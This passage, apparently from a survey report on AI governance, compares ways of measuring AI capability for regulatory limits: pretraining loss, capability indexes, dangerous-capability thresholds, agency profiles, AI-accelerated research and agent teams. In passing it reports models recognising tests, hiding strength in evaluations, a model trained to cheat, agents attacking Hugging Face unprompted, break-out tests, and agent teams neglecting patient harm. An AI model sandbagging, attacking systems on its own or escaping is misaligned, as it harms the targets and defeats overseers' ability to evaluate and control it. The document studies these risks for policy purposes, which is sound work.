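Pachocki doesn't know what the new capabilities will be and warns that developers may not be testing for them yet. He also expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse and models to get better at recognizing tests. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposal in full. Developers would agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross the first one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define "well enough" by a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought.

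The window is an extrapolation from recent progress, and no theory connects a particular loss to a particular ability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the curve. A loss of 0.70 is therefore a reasonable place to pause and assess, but nobody has shown that the danger starts there.

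Loss can't reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor, and nobody knows how low it can go. If some important abilities improve predictions only on the last few hard tokens, a tiny drop in loss near the minimum could matter more than a large drop earlier.

### Did pretraining speed up in 2026?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

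The difference matters for anyone choosing a limit, because going from 0.76 to the window would take about three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He attributes nearly all of the company's progress in that period to later stages of training and to reasoning models, and he thinks pretraining began to improve quickly again only with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, also takes the loss curve as evidence that pretraining hasn't stalled.

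The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is also partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the held-out dataset is small. The dataset also contains only code, so a developer could lower the loss by training on more code without improving the model as much at other tasks.

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may also distort the curve. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and the curve may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and the early part of the curve would be too flat. This could exaggerate the acceleration, but it can't explain the steep fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

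Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though METR finds the change less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable because the companies use different data and units.

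If loss reflected general ability, broad capability scores should have started rising faster at the same time. Two of them, Epoch AI's index and METR's own, show no such change. In a note of December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a long chain of thought. Improving this skill can raise a model's benchmark scores while its loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have gained mostly from better use of tokens in some years and mostly from better prediction in others, which would explain why their scores rose fairly steadily.

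They offer this only as a possible explanation, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports, but it fits what happened to OpenAI's models between 2024 and 2025.

### The weaker model would have stopped first

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's data and agreed that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using loss as a limit was that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He compared the losses on OpenAI's curve with the same models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmark results.

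| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher in capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

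The comparison can also be made with public scores instead of Anthropic's private tests. On Epoch AI's public index, GPT-4o scores 128, o1 142, o3 147 and GPT-4.5 137. The uncertainty ranges for o3 and GPT-4.5 don't overlap.

This is strong evidence against using loss alone to rank finished models. Loss is still relevant, though, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher.

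Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the limit by changing the training set-up in a way that made the loss worse but left the model about as strong. His third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

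### Would a limit on loss still help?

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, considers a simple version of the idea in which developers train no models with lower perplexity for at least the next few months. Its *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that this would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow AI development.

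Their example of gaming is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z. Auditors would easily catch that trick. A subtler one might use training data that raises the loss in a way that is hard to undo. In some cases it may be unclear whether a company is cheating, because it might have good technical reasons for its choices, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once.

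A limit could also leave companies with a growing stock of unused, better algorithms. If a company then broke the agreement, or a rival stole the algorithms, progress could jump. Larsen and colleagues reply that this makes a limit harmful only if the later jump outweighs the time gained. They would like the limit to cover research on pretraining algorithms too.

Larsen and colleagues take the gap in coverage seriously. They think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then design stronger systems despite the limit. The progress from GPT-4o to o3 makes this worry more credible, because it took less than a year and needed almost no improvement in loss. They still prefer an incomplete standard to none, because companies could add to it later.

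Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that companies could easily raise perplexity with little effect on the capabilities they care about, and he would rather cap compute. Davidmanheim answers that most other plausible metrics are easier to game, though he agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is fundamentally insufficient.

Davidmanheim's own complaint is about comparing loss between companies. Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so each token is easier to predict and the loss per token is lower. Suppose one company's model splits a 1,000-character file into 250 tokens, with a loss of 0.80 nats per token, and another's splits it into 320 tokens, with a loss of 0.65. The second model looks much better per token, but its total loss on the file is higher, at 208 nats against 200 for the first.

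Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this distortion. OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment wouldn't be hard and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal. They seem right that the adjustment is easy, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every company's models. That would not remove the other difficulties, because the loss on this dataset would still measure models before reinforcement learning.

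### One score from many benchmarks

Capability scores avoid that problem because developers and outside testers can calculate them for the finished model. But a single benchmark is a poor choice because models eventually score close to its maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% legitimately, and the exam can no longer distinguish between strong models.

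An index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. It uses item response theory, which researchers developed for scoring exams. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematical ability:

probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly = σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, and *a*ⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If *a* is 1, the chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. ECI applies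 the same idea to whole benchmarks.

Models can be compared even if they weren't all given the same tests. Suppose an old model was tested only on an easy benchmark and a new one only on a hard benchmark, but a third model was tested on both. The third model's results link the two benchmarks, so all three models can be placed on one scale. Epoch AI then fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calculates every other score relative to those two.

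According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the method covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal and public data, so scores on the two indices aren't directly comparable.

ECI measures gains that pretraining loss misses. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, around when reasoning models appeared. In an entry added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) in late 2026, nostalgebraist argues that only OpenAI's models began improving faster then, and that Anthropic's did so in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. He suspects that each change marks when the company began using large-scale reinforcement learning.

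The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. In April 2026, Epoch AI found clear acceleration on three of four measures, all of which rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, so the fields suit reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that it has little early data for that measure, but the result is a reason not to assume that an index built mostly from code and mathematics reflects every kind of ability.

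### How long would it take a person?

METR's time horizon looks easier to interpret because its unit is time. METR estimates how long a set of software tasks would take skilled people, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. A system with a five-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person five hours, though the system itself may need only minutes.

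METR's method resembles the item-response model, except that it assumes a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026) tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten.

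The human times are uncertain too. METR uses the average time of people who succeeded and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of five hours could be anywhere from about two hours to more than eleven. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast capabilities are growing than of their current level.

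METR's tests are also reaching their limits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

### What is a point worth?

ECI looks like an exception to Lewis's argument in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has meaningful units, since its formula adds and subtracts abilities. But one can rewrite the formula without changing any of its predictions. Let Θ = e^θ be the new measure of ability and *B* = e^*b* the new measure of difficulty. Then

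probability of a correct answer = Θ^*a* / (Θ^*a* + *B*^*a*)

Three models with abilities of 1, 2 and 3 on the old scale have abilities of 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the new one. The gaps between them are equal on the old scale, but on the new scale the second gap is 2.7 times as large as the first. No test result could show which scale is right, because both fit every result equally well.

On Anthropic's index, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1. Lifland (2026) reports in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that one of Anthropic's internal models scores 186.3, while the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is close to the one between o1 and o3, but the method doesn't ensure that the two gaps represent equal gains in capability, let alone equal increases in danger.

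Minutes of human work are real units of time, but Fithian's result shows that they aren't units of capability either. Converting minutes into difficulty for AI, as he does, could repair the scale, but its units would again come from the statistical model.

Because capability indexes lack units, we can't say that one model is twice as capable as another or that danger rises "in proportion" to a score, though a legal threshold can still rely on the ranking. A smooth change of scale can bend a trend line but can't remove a sharp corner. So if loss alone determined capability, the break in OpenAI's loss in early 2026 should show up in its scores on any such index, unless noise hides it. The choice of units therefore can't explain why METR found no break, which makes METR's explanation about output tokens more plausible.

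### Which comes closer to optimization power?

Loss and some measures of optimization are both in nats, but loss reflects how well a model predicts text rather than how much the model affects outcomes. It equals the unpredictability of the text plus the KL divergence between the text and the model's predictions, so a lower loss means the predictions are closer to the text.

Good prediction helps with steering, but a model can get better at steering without predicting much better. o3, for example, is far more capable than GPT-4o but has almost the same loss. Pachocki himself notes that reasoning in a chain of thought doesn't lower a model's perplexity. If a model solves problems by trying several approaches in writing, the extra search adds to its optimization power but doesn't change its pretraining loss.

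Capability scores track optimization power more closely than pretraining loss does, because most benchmarks test whether a system can bring about a specified result. Some scores can be converted into bits. For example, if a simple baseline program would pass a test once in 1,024 tries and an AI agent passes every time, the agent scores 10 bits.

An index estimates a task's difficulty from how often AI systems fail at it, not from how often a random attempt would succeed, so it doesn't do this conversion. It would therefore rate a hard logic problem well above a subtraction problem worth the same number of bits. This makes the index more useful than optimization power for predicting what a system might be able to do next.

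But the index only measures performance under test conditions, so it can't include what an agent would achieve with a company's money and passwords. It also gives little weight to skills that are hard to grade. A developer could also lower a model's score by testing it with too little run-time compute or by not trying hard to bring out its best work.

Developers can measure pretraining loss during pretraining, before there is an agent to test and before reinforcement learning has added to the model's abilities. A sharp fall in loss is therefore a good reason to prepare stricter tests. Whether a finished model needs stronger safeguards should depend more on its capability scores, which developers would have to update whenever further reinforcement learning or better tools made the model stronger.

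## Which other properties of a system could be tracked instead?

A particular catastrophe may require only a few of the skills that a capability index combines. A model could score higher by getting better at mathematics without becoming more useful to a hacker. Regulators could instead track the specific abilities that could be used to do damage, the features that make a system an agent, how much AI is speeding up AI research, or how a group of agents divides its work.

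### Thresholds based on expected harm

AI companies already test for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, but they define their thresholds very differently. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' policies on hacking. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the result would be "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for hacking.

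To compare them, Anterola and colleagues convert each threshold into expected harm per year. For each kind of attack,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victims $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 6%, the expected harm rises to $120 million, so the model adds $100 million.

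The added harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 if the public can use the model through the developer's servers. The factor is lower if only vetted customers have access, and it can exceed 1 if the weights are published, because anyone can then remove the safeguards. A capability index gives a model the same score regardless of how its developer releases it.

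Expected harm also has real units, so it makes sense to say that one model adds twice as much as another. But expected harm needn't rise in proportion to skill. Suppose a network attack has ten stages, all of which must succeed. A model with an 80% chance at each stage completes the attack 11% of the time. At 90% per stage it succeeds 35% of the time, so a modest gain in skill roughly triples the expected harm.

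Anterola and colleagues measure skill with a test in which an agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. They propose that the first full completion should trigger stronger safeguards. They set the limit at 100 million tokens per attempt, because raising it from 10 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. None of the models in their comparison from before April 2026 finished the attack. That month GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview later finished it in 6 of 10.

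They require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, so that one lucky attempt can't decide the matter. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. A model with a 1% chance of completing the task on each attempt would cross the threshold in about 10% of tests with ten attempts and 63% of tests with a hundred. Requiring the lower end to exceed a figure such as 5% would solve this, but they avoid such a figure because any particular number is harder to defend.

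The dollar estimates are much less certain than the test results. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a developer could keep the added harm below $1 billion a year only by reducing exposure to about 1.5% of its level with public access. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion in harm a year. They describe most of the inputs as their own illustrative assumptions and say that the proposed trigger doesn't depend on them. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number.

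More seriously, the calculation covers only misuse, in which AI helps a person cause harm. No criminal asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so counting criminals' attempts would have missed that attack. Someone could add a category for attacks that agents start themselves, but there is little history to show how often those happen. A list of dangerous capabilities also covers only dangers that someone has thought of. Optimization power appeals to its supporters partly because it doesn't need such a list.

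### What kind of agent is it?

In a 2022 paper on whether power-seeking AI threatens humanity's survival, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the systems that worried him by three conditions. The first is advanced capability, which means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. The second is agentic planning, or making and carrying out plans based on a model of the world. The third is strategic awareness, which means that this model is reasonably accurate about what gaining or keeping power over people would achieve.

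Strategic awareness is the condition a measure of strength is most likely to miss. A program that designs computer chips might outperform every engineer and plan its designs carefully. But if its model of the world contains only the chip, it can't plan to stop people from switching it off.

Carlsmith's conditions describe one route to catastrophe, but a system can do harm without meeting all three. The Claude models that mistook real companies' systems for simulated ones planned skilfully but were badly wrong about what their actions would do. A regulator who acted only on systems with strategic awareness might have missed them.

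In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade agents on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human direction, and efficacy is how much it can affect its environment. Goal complexity is how complicated a goal it can pursue, and generality is the range of roles and tasks it can handle. They consider goal complexity critical for governance because agents with both high goal complexity and high generality could replace human labour in some fields.

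Efficacy is the closest of these to optimization power. Grading it separately shows differences that would be lost in a single number, but then many systems can't be ranked. For example, a self-driving taxi steers a heavy vehicle through traffic on its own but can only drive, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but needs someone else to act on its advice. Neither is higher on every dimension, so to rank them, a regulator would have to decide how much each dimension matters.

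A profile shows a regulator what to change. For example, requiring an agent to get approval before it spends money lowers its autonomy without making the model weaker. But the profile may be misleading if users approve every request without reading it. A profile also leaves out what the agent tends to do. The version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to cheat would probably have much the same profile as the regular version, even though the regular version never carried out the simulated attack on Hugging Face.

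### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Kaplan says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he judges metrics partly by whether they help prevent it. A more direct approach is to estimate how much AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI. This estimate describes a company rather than a single model, but it indicates how soon much stronger models might arrive and how little time there may be to make them safe.

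METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the second half of 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence, given in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

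Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index also has no natural units, so "twice as fast" on one scale can be a different multiple on another.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. If compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, doubling the pace raises the annual gain from 24-fold to 24², or 576-fold. If compute still grows only fourfold, algorithmic efficiency has to grow 144-fold, which means improving about 2.8 times as fast as before.

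Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress 2.8 times as fast would then take about eight times as much labour. Her rough range is four to nine times, and she guesses that about ten times is now needed because the easiest discoveries are made first. That guess is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic employees informally report. But if the overall acceleration is 1.4, the same calculation gives a factor of only about three.

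Counting output can't replace this kind of estimate. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He concludes, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

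### The evidence that readers can't see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and readers have to rely on its judgement.

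This problem is likely to recur, because competitors want evidence about how a company speeds up its research. Even with the data, people can disagree about whether a company has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy sets one at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra, who hadn't seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

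Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate their compute. Anthropic had offered in September to publish more about its own research. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, reports that Amodei had just called on leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

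AI's share of the work could show a shift from helping researchers to making the important decisions, such as which direction to pursue. But it is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up the work. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI does all of it instantly, the project goes only twice as fast. An AI system that contributed one excellent idea might save years while doing very little of the work.

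Oversight matters because an agent is less dangerous if people would notice and stop it when it misbehaved, and no measure of strength takes that into account. Good oversight is hard to tell from mere procedure, since a company could have people review every action and still miss most of the harmful ones.

Anthropic describes compute as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research. But Bot Mutiny reports that midway through METR's assessment, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to its internal risk teams'. This would make all three measurements much more credible if the evaluators could publish their findings.

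### Nine agents and a sepsis test

Dangerous capabilities and agency profiles usually describe one system at a time, but many agents now work in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000.

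Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14. The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients' lives and staying within the budget.

Each team had a manager, which divided the project into eight parts, and eight coders that couldn't message each other. Claude Mythos Preview's teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the same model working alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6, and 5 points or less for two less capable models. The more capable models had larger gaps on this task, but not when the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others.

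Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, whether any noticed harm to patients, and whether any tried to fix it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. For the news recommender, the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

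The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one coder responsibility for the whole system, with permission to change any file. Neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably helped, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

The sum of nine agents' individual strengths would be the same whether or not one of them had this responsibility. Measuring the whole team's optimization power could show the difference, but only if outcomes were ranked the right way. Programs that missed more sepsis cases also tended to cost less, so ranking outcomes by cost would make the less safe team look like the stronger optimizer.

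The experiments used only Claude models and goals designed to conflict, with the single agent's choice as the standard of safe behaviour. They are still good evidence that testing a model alone can mislead evaluators about how safe a team of its copies will be.

### How do the candidates compare?

| Candidate | Clearly defined | Measurable before harm | Rises with danger | Comparable across systems | Hard to game |
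|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Pretraining loss | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Capability indexes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Dangerous-capability thresholds | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Agency profiles | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Speed-up of AI research | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
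| Organisation of agent teams | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

Optimization power is only partly defined because there is no agreed way to choose the ranking and baseline for an AI agent. It is somewhat hard to game because a system can't reduce its real effect on the world without becoming less powerful, although it can hide its strength in a test.

Sara Hooker would probably say that training compute doesn't rise with danger, but it is still a reasonable guide to danger among models from the same year. It also isn't clearly hard to game, mainly because of distillation.

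Because of Kaplan's objection, pretraining loss does not count as hard to game, though Davidmanheim considers most alternatives worse. It is only partly comparable across systems because it leaves out reinforcement learning.

Capability indexes are rated "yes" for comparability because a legal threshold only requires that systems can be ranked. Their scores only partly track danger, since the most capable model in Anthropic's break-out tests never tried to break out.

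Dangerous-capability thresholds rely on test scores that rise with danger only in the domains the tests cover. Scores are comparable across companies only if every company uses the same test and token budget. As with an index, a developer can still deliberately keep a model's score low.

Agency profiles are easy to game because a company can describe an agent as supervised when users actually let it run alone. The speed-up of AI research can be only partly measured before harm occurs, because no one can observe it until a company's research has already accelerated, and outsiders depend on that company for the data. For agent teams, an auditor can check beforehand whether anyone is responsible for the whole system, but there is no agreed scale for how well a team is organised.
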